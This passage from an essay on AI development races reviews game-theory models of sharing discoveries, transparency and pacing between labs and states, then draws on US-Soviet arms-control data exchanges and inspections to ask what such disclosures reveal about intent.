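*Starting Small and Commitment*, which models uncertainty on both sides, finds that two well-intentioned partners can cooperate in this way however pessimistic they are at the start. Kydd reached the same conclusion about mistrustful states, although with the payoffs in the table no first step worked when trust was below 1/8. A long relationship helps rivals because the first of many steps can be tiny. But a discount factor of 0.9 could reflect a 10% chance each period that the race will end. The race would then last ten periods on average, far fewer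 than the 26 in the example.

Andreoni and Samuelson tested the idea of starting small in a laboratory experiment. Players played a prisoner's dilemma twice, with the total stakes fixed but split differently between the rounds. As the theory predicted, players did best when most of the stakes came in the second round. In the theory, the second round should ideally be one and a half to two times as large as the first, which puts 33% to 40% of the stakes in the first round. In the earlier two-round example, a first round of that size was too small to separate the types.

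The two results concern different questions. Andreoni and Samuelson looked for the split of stakes between rounds that earned players the most money. Many people cooperate in such games simply because they like to. A small first round encourages cooperation, even from players who plan to betray later, so cooperating reveals less about a player's intentions. Andreoni and Samuelson's model predicts that as more of the stakes move to the second round, mutual cooperation in the first becomes more likely to end in betrayal.

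The best-known plan for starting small between states is Graduated Reciprocation in Tension-Reduction (GRIT), which the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed in 1962. According to the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013), Osgood wanted the United States to take conciliatory steps without waiting for a deal. Each step would be small and reversible enough to be safe, but large enough to convince the Soviet Union that something had changed. If the Soviet Union responded in kind, the next step would be bigger. In June 1963 President Kennedy announced a halt to atmospheric nuclear tests. The Soviet Union reciprocated, and the two countries soon agreed on the Limited Test Ban Treaty.

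Bidgood and Revill (2026), in *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust*, give partly different advice after studying three American and Soviet initiatives. To make reciprocation more likely, they recommend steps that are costly and difficult to reverse. They also recommend taking a step when both sides are at similar stages of military modernisation. To build trust, they suggest discussing it privately before announcing it, so that the other side is less likely to dismiss it as propaganda. They acknowledge that three cases can't establish general rules.

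The disagreement over reversibility is a version of the Goldilocks argument, but sharing information partly avoids the choice between safe steps and convincing ones. Each disclosure is irreversible because a rival can't unlearn a technique, but the developer can stop sharing at any time. It can therefore follow Osgood by keeping each disclosure small and still satisfy Bidgood and Revill's condition, though a very small disclosure may not be costly enough to convince anyone.

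### Trading discoveries for restraint

In the cases discussed so far, both sides share. Stafford and Trager (2022) model a bargain in which only the leader shares, and in return the laggard gives up research towards a dangerous technology. Their paper, *The IAEA Solution*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), is named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear technology and checks that they aren't building weapons.

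In the model, two states accumulate AI discoveries, and at some unknown point a further discovery will produce transformative AI. The winner then gains a lasting benefit, and the loser bears a lasting cost. Research also risks accidents that harm both. Under the bargain, each time the leader makes a new discovery it hands over an older one, so the laggard stays the same distance behind. The leader keeps the final discovery to itself. If the leader stops sharing, or if the laggard does any research, both return to racing.

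No outside authority has to enforce the arrangement. The laggard receives a stream of discoveries without paying for research, and would lose it by cheating. The leader is sure to reach transformative AI first and avoids the accidents that a second research programme would cause. The leader keeps sharing because the laggard stays close enough behind for its threat to resume the race to remain credible.

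Paying the laggard to stay out doesn't always have this property. The gap would widen as the leader made discoveries, until the laggard could no longer race effectively and the leader could stop paying. A laggard that foresaw this would start racing before then, and a leader that foresaw that would stop paying even earlier, so the deal might never begin. A single large payment fails because the laggard can take the money and race anyway. However, Stafford and Trager find cases where regular payments work and sharing doesn't. Sharing has the advantage when ordinary discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is probably a long way off.

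According to *The IAEA Solution*, when the prize is large, the bargain can prevent a race only if the gap between leader and laggard is neither too large nor too small. A laggard close behind prefers to try to win, while a leader far ahead has little to fear from a race and prefers to keep its discoveries to itself. In one numerical example, the loser of the race loses 4 per period and the winner gains 1. The laggard refuses the bargain when it is one discovery behind, both accept when it is two behind, and the leader refuses when it is three or more behind.

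Lowering the penalty for defeat from 4 to 1 makes the bargain impossible at any gap, because the leader no longer fears a race enough to give something up to avoid it. High stakes can therefore help this kind of cooperation, whereas in the monthly game a larger prize only strengthened the temptation to cheat. The upper limit on the gap also depends on the value of ordinary discoveries. If they are worth little, a distant laggard drops out whether or not the leader shares, and if they are worth a great deal, the bargain fails at every gap.

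Stafford and Trager also consider what happens when one side can't see what the other is doing. A laggard that did research in secret would still have to pay for it and risk an accident that revealed it, for a chance at a prize that might be far off. For some values of the model's parameters, the laggard does better to accept the leader's discoveries and do no research. If the leader's discoveries are hidden instead, the two can agree that the leader will share one at each fixed date. The laggard then only has to check that each one arrives, although the deal may collapse if the leader has bad luck and runs out of discoveries.

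Both results hold only under some conditions, and in each case only one side is unable to see whether the other is cheating. They don't show that the bargain would survive if both could cheat unseen. Stafford and Trager argue that large-scale cheating would probably be visible because it requires hiring people and acquiring resources. That is less reassuring if a laggard could make a breakthrough with a small team and hardware it already had.

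One historical example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Early American and Soviet drafts only banned the spread of nuclear weapons. States without nuclear weapons objected, and several of them could have built some within a decade, so the final treaty also promised access to peaceful nuclear technology. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons but only nine have, though this is partly because of American and Soviet security guarantees.

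Historians dispute whether the United States saw the treaty as a trade of technology for restraint. The effects of the assistance are also uncertain. Some studies that Stafford and Trager cited found that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek weapons, but one of them also found that joining the treaty made a country less likely to start a weapons programme. An AI leader would face the same difficulty in choosing what to share, because a discovery valuable enough to keep a laggard out of the race might also help it re-enter.

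## Does more transparency make a race safer?

In the monthly game, detecting cheating sooner could only make it less attractive. Transparency has mixed effects in models where the developers also share the risk of a disaster. Faster information can make it harder for restraint to begin, and a developer that reveals how close it is to its rival can make both of them more reckless. The effect depends largely on whether the information concerns a rival's decision to stop, its position in the race, or the research behind that position.

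### News that a rival has stopped

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms developing the same dangerous technology. Each advances at a fixed speed until it decides to stop, and it can't restart. A firm's profits rise as its own technology advances and fall as its rival's does. While either firm is still developing, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits. Once both have stopped, the danger is over and they keep earning from what they have built.

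If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither firm goes past a certain level of technology in any equilibrium. At that level, the danger of going further outweighs the extra profit, even for a firm whose rival has stopped and left it free to pull ahead. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and stop too.

If the news takes time to arrive, stopping first is risky. The firm's profits shrink as its rival advances, and disaster may strike before the rival notices. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the discount rate is 0.1, the disaster rate is 1, a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 0.5, and its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 0.25. If these are yearly rates, disaster is on average a year away for as long as anyone keeps developing. The danger exceeds the gain from progress, so each firm would stop at once if it knew that the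 other had. Measured in years of current profit, the possible outcomes are worth:

- both stop now: 1/0.1 = 10
- both race until disaster: 1/(0.1 + 1 − 0.5 + 0.25) ≈ 1.18
- one stops and the other never does: 1/(0.1 + 1 + 0.25) ≈ 0.74 to the one that stops

Let ω be the yearly rate at which news of a stop arrives, so that the average delay is 1/ω years. If the rival stops as soon as it hears, stopping first is worth

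0.74 + 9.26 × ω/(ω + 1.35)

The 9.26 is what the firm gains if its rival stops too (10 − 0.74). The fraction reduces this gain to allow for the delay, the profits lost in the meantime and the chance that disaster comes first. Stopping first is worth the same as racing when

ω = (0.1 × 0.5)/(1 − 0.5 + 0.25) = 1/15

If news arrives more slowly than this, racing until disaster and stopping together are both equilibria. If it arrives faster, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium. An average delay of 15 years is short enough, even though the news then has only a 1 in 16 chance of arriving before disaster, because a joint stop is worth more than eight times as much as a race.

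Above the minimum, faster news also shortens the race. Each firm would prefer to stop second, because it can gain some ground before it hears that the other has stopped. When news travels quickly, that gain is small, so neither firm holds out for long.

### When a rival might never stop

Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that some firms never stop, whatever their rivals do. Such a firm is worse than an exploiter, because the threat of retaliation can restrain an exploiter. Fudenberg and Koh measure trust by the odds that a rival is willing to stop. Odds of 0.09 mean 9 willing rivals for every 100 that will never stop, or a chance of about 8%. In the payoff table, the chance had to be one half, but much less trust can be enough here because a joint stop is so valuable.

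Two willing firms could stop together on an agreed date, or one could stop first and hope that the other follows. Either way, a firm that stops gets 0.74 instead of 1.18 if its rival never stops. Against 100 such rivals, it loses about 43.6 in total. It will stop only if it gains more than that from the 9 willing rivals.

When two firms agree to stop on a set date, each may be tempted to keep going until it has proof that the other has stopped. If the rival is willing to stop, a firm that waits for proof loses 5/(ω + 0.6), because the danger continues while it waits. This loss is larger when news is slow (low ω), so the firm then does better to stop on the date. Faster news reduces the loss and makes waiting more tempting, but if both firms wait, neither stops. Fast news also helps a firm that stops first, because a willing rival will follow sooner.

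| Average delay | Gain from stopping on an agreed date, 9 willing rivals | Gain from stopping first, 9 willing rivals | Loss, 100 rivals that never stop | Will a willing firm stop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 months | 50.0 | 11.2 | 43.6 | Yes, on an agreed date |
| 12 months | 28.1 | 31.5 | 43.6 | No |
| 6 months | 17.3 | 45.8 | 43.6 | Yes, even if it has to go first |

The agreed date fails once ω exceeds about 0.43, an average delay of 28 months. Being the first to stop becomes worthwhile only when ω reaches about 1.79, a delay of just under seven months. Between these rates, both firms race until disaster in every equilibrium, even if both would have been willing to stop. A monitoring scheme that cut the delay from 40 months to 12 would therefore make the race more dangerous.

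Safety isn't assured even beyond 1.79. Fudenberg and Koh's result only puts an upper limit on the chance that two willing firms race forever: 90% if news is delayed by six months, and 30% if it is instant.

Faster news does harm only within a narrow range of trust, at odds between about 0.07 and 0.13 with these parameters. Above that range, stopping first becomes worthwhile before the agreed date fails. Below odds of about 0.05, the firms race however fast the news is. Developers can't measure their trust in each other this precisely, so they wouldn't know whether better monitoring would do harm.

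### Progress hidden inside a company

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can speed up, slow down, pause and resume. Safety research advances at its own steady rate, which is slower than the firms' top speed. Disaster is possible only while the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research, so the danger continues during a pause until safety research catches up.

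The paper compares two patterns of behaviour, racing and pacing. In racing, both firms always go at full speed. In pacing, a leader that isn't too far ahead of safety research waits for the research and its rival to catch up, and then both firms advance at the speed of the research. Which pattern is stable depends on how dangerous it is to get ahead of safety research.

As an illustration, suppose a year of full-speed development raises a firm's profits at a rate of 0.2 and lowers its rival's at a rate of 0.1. Safety research moves at half the firms' top speed, and the disaster rate is constant whenever a firm is ahead of it. The cutoffs are then

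(1 − 0.5) × (0.2 − 0.1) = 0.05 and (1 − 0.5) × 0.2 = 0.10

If the yearly disaster rate is below 0.05, the extra growth from racing is worth the danger and permanent pacing is not an equilibrium. Above 0.10, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not, because a firm would do better to slow down for a while even if its rival always raced. Between the two rates, both pacing and racing are equilibria, as in an assurance game.

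The analysis so far assumes that each firm can see the other's progress. In practice, companies use new models internally before releasing them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a lag between developing a model and deploying it. Until it is deployed, the model earns nothing, poses no danger and is invisible to the rival. A firm that breaks the agreed pace can therefore race unnoticed for the whole lag. If the lag is a year and safety progresses at half the speed of a racing firm, the firm gains a lead worth six months of full-speed work. It keeps this lead even if the rival starts racing as soon as it finds out.

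With a discount rate of 0.3 in the same illustration, pacing is worth 4. If h is the disaster rate and L is the lag in years, breaking the pace is worth

(1 − e^(−aL))/a + e^(−aL)/b, where a = 0.15 + h and b = 0.2 + h

The first term covers profits before the rival finds out, and the second covers profits after. At a disaster rate of 0.06, pacing survives a lag of up to about 10 months. That limit rises to two years at 0.07 and about six years at 0.09. At 0.10 or above, pacing can survive a lag of any length. Below 0.05, it fails however short the lag is.

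Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before deployment. A firm could do this by hosting evaluators from an outside organisation such as METR, which tests advanced AI models. Shortening the lag never hurts in this model because each firm knows that the other wants only profits. Fast news was harmful in *Racing to Ruin* because of uncertainty about whether a rival would race no matter what. The model probably understates the value of early disclosure, since an AI system could cause a disaster inside the company before release.

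Sharing safety research could also help by making safety advance faster. If safety advanced at three quarters of the firms' top speed instead of half, the cutoffs in the illustration would fall to 0.025 and 0.05, and a disaster rate of 0.07 would rule out the racing equilibrium. The firms would then have better reasons for restraint even if they learned nothing about each other's intentions from the sharing. But Fudenberg and Koh take the speed of safety research as given, so they don't examine whether firms would choose to contribute to it.

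### Learning who is ahead

Capability figures can reveal a broken promise, but they also show a rival how close the race is. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) examines how this knowledge affects safety. In its model, two states start with different levels of capability, and each decides how much care to take. More care lowers a state's performance and therefore its chance of winning. The winner then uses the technology, which causes a disaster if the winner's care proves insufficient. In the main example, a state receives 1 if it wins safely, 0.1 if its rival wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster.

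The model compares three situations: states know neither side's capability, only their own, or both. It also varies decisiveness, or how strongly performance rather than luck determines the winner. A performance lead of 0.1 gives a 55% chance of winning at a decisiveness of 2 and a 65% chance at 6.

When both capabilities are known and the better performer always wins, the leader takes as much care as it can without letting its rival overtake it. The chance of disaster is 89% if its lead in capability is 0.1, 50% if the lead is 0.45, and zero if the lead is 0.9 or more. The laggard takes hardly any care whatever the gap, but this does no harm because it never gets to use the technology. Its carelessness would matter if the loser's system could also cause a disaster, and Emery-Xu and colleagues find that races become more dangerous as the loser's share of the risk grows.

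A race becomes more dangerous when states learn that they are close in capability, and safer when they learn that they are far apart. Overall, across all possible gaps, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge when decisiveness is above about 6, and safer when it is below. At lower decisiveness, luck matters enough that even close rivals gain little by cutting safety, whereas under secrecy a weak state that fears it is behind keeps taking risks. States that don't know even their own capability are always at least as safe as states that know only their own, because they can't tell whether cutting corners would help them.

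Emery-Xu and colleagues expect races to be less decisive early on, when nobody knows which research will succeed, and more decisive near the end. If they are right, publishing capability figures would be safest early and could do harm near the end, when developers have the most reason to want reassurance about each other. The exact switching point of 6 depends on the other numbers in the example. In a forum summary, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager also warn against relying too heavily on any one model, including their own.

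Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the argument with four historical cases, including the US-Soviet missile race. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States rushed to build intercontinental missiles. By 1961 it had 40 and had learned that the Soviet Union had 4. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000. Emery-Xu and colleagues think that accurate, credible disclosure might have prevented this race. It would also have exposed the Soviet weakness that Khrushchev was trying to hide.

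The launch of Sputnik in October 1957 had a different effect. It showed the Americans beyond doubt that a rival they had underestimated was slightly ahead. They made their own delayed programme a priority and launched a satellite four months later. South Africa, by contrast, kept its nuclear weapons programme secret and built six bombs without setting off a race. The fourth case is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states accept that they are too far behind to compete. These four cases fit the model, but they can't test it because they were chosen to illustrate it, and each has other plausible explanations. South Africa's neighbours, for instance, might have been unable to race even if they had known.

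A developer with good intentions can hurt itself by revealing its position in the race. If the race is close and winning it would be decisive, a trustworthy developer may withhold its capability figures to avoid provoking its rival. Silence about capabilities is therefore weaker evidence of bad faith than silence about an accident. A neutral evaluator could reduce the danger by confirming that both developers are keeping to an agreed pace without telling either one who is ahead.

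### Publishing the research itself

A developer that publishes its methods shows its rivals where it stands and also lets them catch up. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) calculates what would happen if every lab published its capability findings immediately. The model covers the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In it, three labs each choose how much of their computing power to use for making AI more capable.

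When the labs race, they spend 50% on capability research, the period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Under a common rule that serves their joint interest, they spend 0.06%, the period lasts 69 months and the chance of catastrophe is 6%. The common rule therefore nearly halts capability research, although progress continues because the labs' computing power keeps growing.

The labs race because each weighs the danger of speed against its own gains. Gan measures danger by the accumulated hazard, the disaster rate added up over the whole period. A racing lab will accept another month of delay only if it lowers the accumulated hazard by at least 0.083. Impatience accounts for 0.0025 of this. Another 0.005 arises because each lab counts only a third of the danger its speed creates for all three. The remaining 0.075 comes from the better odds of winning a commercial prize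 by arriving early. Under the common rule, only the impatience remains, so the labs accept a month's delay for a reduction of 0.0025.

If every lab publishes everything immediately, all three work from the same frontier and none can get ahead, so speed no longer improves a lab's chance of the prize. When one lab does extra research, it brings forward everyone's arrival and adds danger, each by a third as much as if all three had done the same. Each lab therefore weighs speed against danger exactly as the industry as a whole would, and all three slow to the coordinated pace. An exploiter would slow down too, since it could no longer gain an advantage, so this kind of openness makes the race safer without revealing any lab's type.

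Gan names three ways in which real releases fall short. A lab that publishes late keeps a head start in the meantime, research it never publishes gives it a private reason to speed up, and published findings also reach foreign rivals, which the model leaves out. The model also doesn't explain why a lab would start publishing if the others didn't. It does show that one lab can achieve little by slowing down alone. If one lab adopts the coordinated pace, the other two cut their research only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%.

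Checking how much computing power labs devote to safety has less effect than having them publish their findings. If every lab had to raise safety's share of its computing power from 5% to 25%, racing labs would respond by spending more on capability research, and the chance of catastrophe would still be 54%. Gan therefore expects that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, will not slow the race, because it provides for safety audits but does not limit how fast labs develop AI.

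The 18 months and the 75% are inputs that Gan took from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then uses the model to calculate how strong competition must be to produce such a race, and what a common rule would change. If the chance of catastrophe starts at 25% instead, coordination lowers it to about 4%. The direction of the effect is more reliable than the figure of 69 months.

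### How people behave when they can see the race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people respond to a rival's visible progress. Participants recruited online played in pairs as competing technology companies. In each round, a player chose either Safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, or Unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps. Two Safe players earned 1 each and two Unsafe players earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6.

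The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever had gone further won 100, and players who tied split the prize. But a player who won or tied could lose everything earned in the race. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time had a 30% chance of losing everything.

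Fernández Domingos and Han predicted before the experiment that people would choose Safe more often at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and that their general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. They then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants and found that a rival's last move was the strongest predictor of a participant's choice. In the most detailed analysis, if a participant in an average position had just chosen Safe, seeing a rival choose Unsafe multiplied the odds of an Unsafe choice by about 1.8.

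Position mattered too, but the evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, the odds of an Unsafe choice were about a third higher for each step a participant was behind (p = 0.048). When the analysis didn't adjust for the participant's first move, the effect was smaller and could have been due to chance (p = 0.113). Among participants who had just chosen Unsafe, by contrast, those further ahead were somewhat more likely to choose Unsafe again. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that these analyses were exploratory and can't establish cause.

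All participants could see their rival's position and past choices, so the experiment can't show whether hiding this information would have led to safer choices. It does suggest that rivals may copy visible restraint as well as visible recklessness, and it gives some reason to doubt that telling a laggard how far behind it is will make it take fewer risks. But the players risked only their own earnings, whereas in the formal models a disaster hurts everyone.

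### Which assumptions matter most

*Racing to Ruin* depends on firms being unable to restart. If they could, the threat of resuming might help them to stop earlier, but it might also sustain a race beyond the point at which they would otherwise have stopped. The model also assumes that the danger ends once both firms stop. If existing systems remained dangerous, Fudenberg and Koh show that a firm would stop only when its profit growth fell below

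growth in the disaster rate / (discount rate + disaster rate)

Suppose the disaster rate is rising by 0.05 a year and the discount rate is 0.1. If the current disaster rate is 0.1, a firm stops when its profits would grow at a rate below 0.25, so a firm with a growth rate of 0.2 stops. If the current disaster rate is 0.4, the threshold falls to 0.1 and the same firm continues, because it has less of a future to protect. Sharing evidence that existing systems are more dangerous than everyone thought could therefore prolong the race. Evidence that the next system would be much more dangerous than current ones would still encourage both sides to stop.

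Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that equally capable rivals are most dangerous when each knows where the other stands, while Gan concludes that labs are safest when they share everything. They differ on whether a developer can still gain a lead by its own efforts. Emery-Xu and colleagues consider two equal states that can each hope to win by taking less care, whereas Gan's labs must publish every finding immediately and so can't get ahead. Partial openness could therefore be worse than either secrecy or full openness. If labs published enough to catch up with each other but kept their newest work private, each would know the race was close and still have a way to win it.

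## What did arms-control data exchanges reveal about intent?

The missile race that Emery-Xu and colleagues describe began with bad guesses about Soviet factories. From 1979 the superpowers replaced some of the guessing with data exchanges, in which the parties to an arms-control agreement regularly declare their weapons or activities to each other. A state could then judge its rival by the figures it declared, how much checking it allowed, or the weapons it gave up, and the figures were usually the least informative of the three.

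Taking part in talks revealed little about intent either. A state may negotiate because it is becoming more cooperative, but it may also want to gain an advantage or to stabilize the rivalry without giving up any of its aims, and any of these motives could lead it to sign the same treaty. Commentators nonetheless often treat negotiations as a sign of growing cooperation, as Maurer (2018) observes in *The Purposes of Arms Control*.

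### Figures the other side already had

President Carter and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT II, a treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, in June 1979. In the earlier SALT talks, the Soviet delegation had declined to give figures for its own forces, so the two sides had worked from American estimates. This time American negotiators insisted on an agreed list, and the Soviet Union gave official figures for these forces for the first time. Its chief negotiator, Vladimir Semenov, reportedly told his American counterpart that the Americans had just repealed four hundred years of Russian history. The Soviet Union declared 1,398 launchers for intercontinental missiles, 950 launchers for submarine missiles and 156 heavy bombers, 2,504 in all. The United States declared 2,283.

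The treaty did not provide for inspections, so each side relied on its own satellites and other intelligence, which arms-control treaties call national technical means. Each side could use these to count the other's missile silos, submarines and bombers fairly well. American officials accepted the Soviet totals, which the treaty documents list as agreed data. In 1984 the Reagan administration reported that the Soviet Union had probably deployed some banned SS-16 missiles, on evidence it admitted was ambiguous, but the totals held up.

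Because the United States could already count most of these weapons, a hostile Soviet leadership would have lost little by declaring them. The figures were therefore weak evidence of intent, although they broke a habit of secrecy, which made it easier to ask for fuller declarations later. Cuts would have been better evidence. The *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* would have capped each side at 2,400 launchers and bombers, falling to 2,250 from January 1981, and forced the Soviet Union to remove about 250. But Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, an invasion that accurate missile figures had given no warning of. Carter then asked the Senate to set the treaty aside, and it never came into force.

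### Missiles destroyed in front of inspectors

President Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December 1987. It banned all US and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Many of these missiles were on mobile launchers that satellites could easily miss, so each side could learn something new from the other's declarations. At the time of the signing, a table in the Los Angeles Times' *The Washington Summit* listed 20 Soviet SS-23s, a type of missile that the ban only just covered. The Soviet Union later destroyed 239 of them.

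The INF Treaty was the first to introduce extensive data exchange and on-site inspection, according to *Treaty between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*, a history by NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear risks. Each side listed its missiles, launchers and bases, and the other sent inspectors to check the list and watch the destruction. Lajoie, the head of the American inspection agency, led a team to the Kapustin Yar test range in August 1988 for the first Soviet elimination. In *The INF Treaty*, he recalls that his inspectors had complete access to the missiles. Their hosts had opened both ends of the canister so that the team could take measurements and confirm that the missile was an SS-20. *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (Harahan, 2019) records that the Soviet Union destroyed the last of its 654 SS-20s in May 1991. In all, it destroyed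 1,846 missiles, and the United States destroyed 846.

Destroying missiles revealed more about Soviet intent than sharing data about them did. An SS-20 had three warheads and could reach any capital in Western Europe, so a Soviet leadership that wanted to intimidate NATO's European members lost more by destroying it than one that wanted only to defend its own territory. That difference made the destruction evidence of defensive intent. The evidence is somewhat weaker because the Soviet Union also benefited when the United States gave up Pershing II missiles that could hit Soviet targets within minutes. Inspections confirmed that the Soviet missiles were destroyed. The exchanged data mattered mainly because it established how many missiles had to be destroyed and what inspectors should look for.

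But the Soviet figures left out 72 SS-23 missiles. The Soviet Union had transferred them to Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia and East Germany, 24 to each, two years before the signing, according to the Arms Control Association's *Bulgaria, Slovakia Still Hold SS 23s* (1997). In October 1989 the Soviet Union declared that it had finished destroying its SS-23s, and in March 1990 East Germany announced that it was destroying some combat-ready ones of its own. The Roanoke Times' *Soviet-Made Rockets May Violate Pact* (1990) reported that an American military mission driving through East Germany had photographed what looked like a battalion of them. Three weeks later, another Roanoke Times report said that the United States had questioned the Soviet Union after an East German news report about the missiles. Soviet officials confirmed all three transfers when asked.

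The missiles had stayed hidden for about five years, including more than two after the signing. Inspectors visited only the sites on the list, so they missed them. Hyde (1990), in *The SS-23 Issue*, a statement in the Congressional Record, said the discovery brought "an uneasiness to our dealings with President Gorbachev". The hidden missiles amounted to only about 4% of what the Soviet Union destroyed, and the declaration may even have been literally true, since the missiles belonged to its allies by then. Trust suffered because the missiles had been kept secret. West Germany also had missiles outside the treaty, but everyone knew about them and its government had publicly promised to get rid of them. An AI developer could leave a similar gap by declaring every model it runs itself but omitting a copy held by a partner.

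Former Soviet allies each decided on their own to destroy their missiles, and the last were destroyed in 2002, according to *Implementing the INF-Treaty*. The treaty's inspections had ended as planned in 2001. The State Department found Russia in violation of the missile ban in every annual report from 2014 to 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. Russia accused the United States in turn, and the United States withdrew in 2019. Gorbachev's government may well have been sincere in 1987, but as Jervis warned, leaders cannot bind their successors.

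### Equipment that left before the count

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), which 22 states signed in Paris on 19 November 1990, limited tanks, artillery, armoured vehicles, combat aircraft and attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Urals. Each state declared its holdings and listed the units that others could inspect.

Before signing the treaty, the Soviet Union greatly reduced what it would have to count. The Heritage Foundation's *Moscow's Actions Jeopardize Conventional Arms Control* estimates that it moved at least 15,000 tanks to the Asian side of the Urals, where the treaty did not apply. This meant it would have to destroy less than half as many weapons as Western governments had expected. The move was legal, and Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze told those governments about it. The Soviet Union also transferred 6,289 items to naval infantry, coastal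 defence, civil defence and missile forces, and claimed that equipment in such units didn't count. The number of units open to inspection dropped from about 1,500 to fewer than 1,000.

Western governments' dispute with the Soviet Union "arose upon signature" because the Soviet Union's own data showed which equipment it had failed to count, according to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Statements* that eventually settled the matter. Many signatories, including the United States, suspended ratification. When the Soviet defence minister, Dmitry Yazov, defended the exemptions, the American negotiator James Woolsey told him that Washington would accept them "over my dead body". The Soviet Union submitted updated data in February 1991 but kept the disputed exemptions.

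In May Gorbachev sent the chief of the General Staff, Mikhail Moiseyev, to Washington with orders not to come home until he had resolved the problem, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Russia Balks on the CFE, Threatening Regional Security*. In June the Soviet Union corrected its data and pledged to destroy or convert 14,500 tanks, artillery pieces and armoured vehicles east of the Urals by the end of 1995, equipment the treaty didn't cover.

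The original declaration suggested that the Soviet Union wanted to keep as much equipment as it could. The June pledge was better evidence of a wish to cooperate, because it meant giving up weapons that the Soviet Union had already moved out of the treaty's reach. But the two acts partly reflected the wishes of different people. The General Staff had strongly opposed counting the disputed units, while Gorbachev was willing to give way to save the treaty. In August 1991 Yazov joined the failed coup against him. A Western official judging whether the Soviet Union was trustworthy would have been judging two factions at once. Outsiders could face the same problem with a company whose safety staff and product managers disagree about what to disclose.

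Gorbachev had sent a clearer signal in December 1988, when he announced that he would withdraw troops and tanks from Eastern Europe without waiting for a treaty. *Status of Soviet Unilateral Withdrawal*, an American intelligence assessment, reported that about halfway through the period he had set, the Soviet Union had removed roughly half of the promised equipment and units. It projected that the cuts would significantly reduce Soviet combat capability in the region, though the remaining forces would still be able to mount smaller offensives. No data exchange was necessary, because the withdrawals were visible and would have weakened any planned attack.

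### Declarations that nobody checked

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germ weapons but provides for no inspections. In 1986 its members agreed to submit annual declarations, called confidence-building measures, on matters such as high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease. In 1991 they added vaccine factories and past weapons programmes. The declarations are politically but not legally binding, and in most years fewer than half of the members have submitted one. A missing declaration reveals little about intent, because many of the governments that don't submit one have no weapons programme and lack the staff or interest to fill in the forms.

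The Soviet Union submitted declarations from 1987 but left out a secret biological weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. One warning had come in 1979, when an anthrax leak from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk killed more than 60 people and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The best evidence came from Vladimir Pasechnik, director of one of the programme's institutes, who defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992, and Russia's declaration that year acknowledged it, though Western governments thought the account incomplete.

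The early Soviet declarations about biological laboratories looked much like those of a government with nothing to hide. They were weak evidence of intent because nobody had the right to visit a laboratory and check them. Vladimir Pasechnik's defection revealed far more about Soviet intentions, which supports Brundage's case for rewarding whistleblowers.

Chemical weapons declarations were more accurate, but they were misleading in another way. In September 1989, the American and Soviet foreign ministers signed a memorandum in Wyoming under which their countries would first exchange general data on their stockpiles and arrange visits, and later exchange details and hold trial inspections. The Soviet Union declared about 40,000 tonnes of chemical agents. International inspectors confirmed in 2017 that Russia had destroyed a stockpile of about that size.

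Soviet chemists had secretly developed a new family of nerve agents, now called Novichok. One of the chemists, Vil Mirzayanov, revealed the work in the early 1990s, and the Russian authorities arrested him. In 2018, months after Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile of 40,000 tonnes, attackers used a Novichok agent in Salisbury, England. Destroying the stockpile was a real sacrifice, but the weapons were ageing and dangerous to store. The research Russia kept secret was much smaller and easier to hide, and it was better evidence of Russia's plans.

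### Why thorough inspection is rare

Declarations mean little without checks, yet states don't agree to check everything. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that inspections good enough to reassure one side may leave the other open to attack. An inspector who looks for banned missiles at a base also learns how well it is defended.

In one model of arms control, one state might build weapons and the other monitors it. For an agreement to hold, the monitoring must be likely enough to catch cheating that the first state won't try it. It must also reveal little enough that the second state would rather keep the agreement than use what it has learned to attack or to build weapons designed to defeat those it has inspected.

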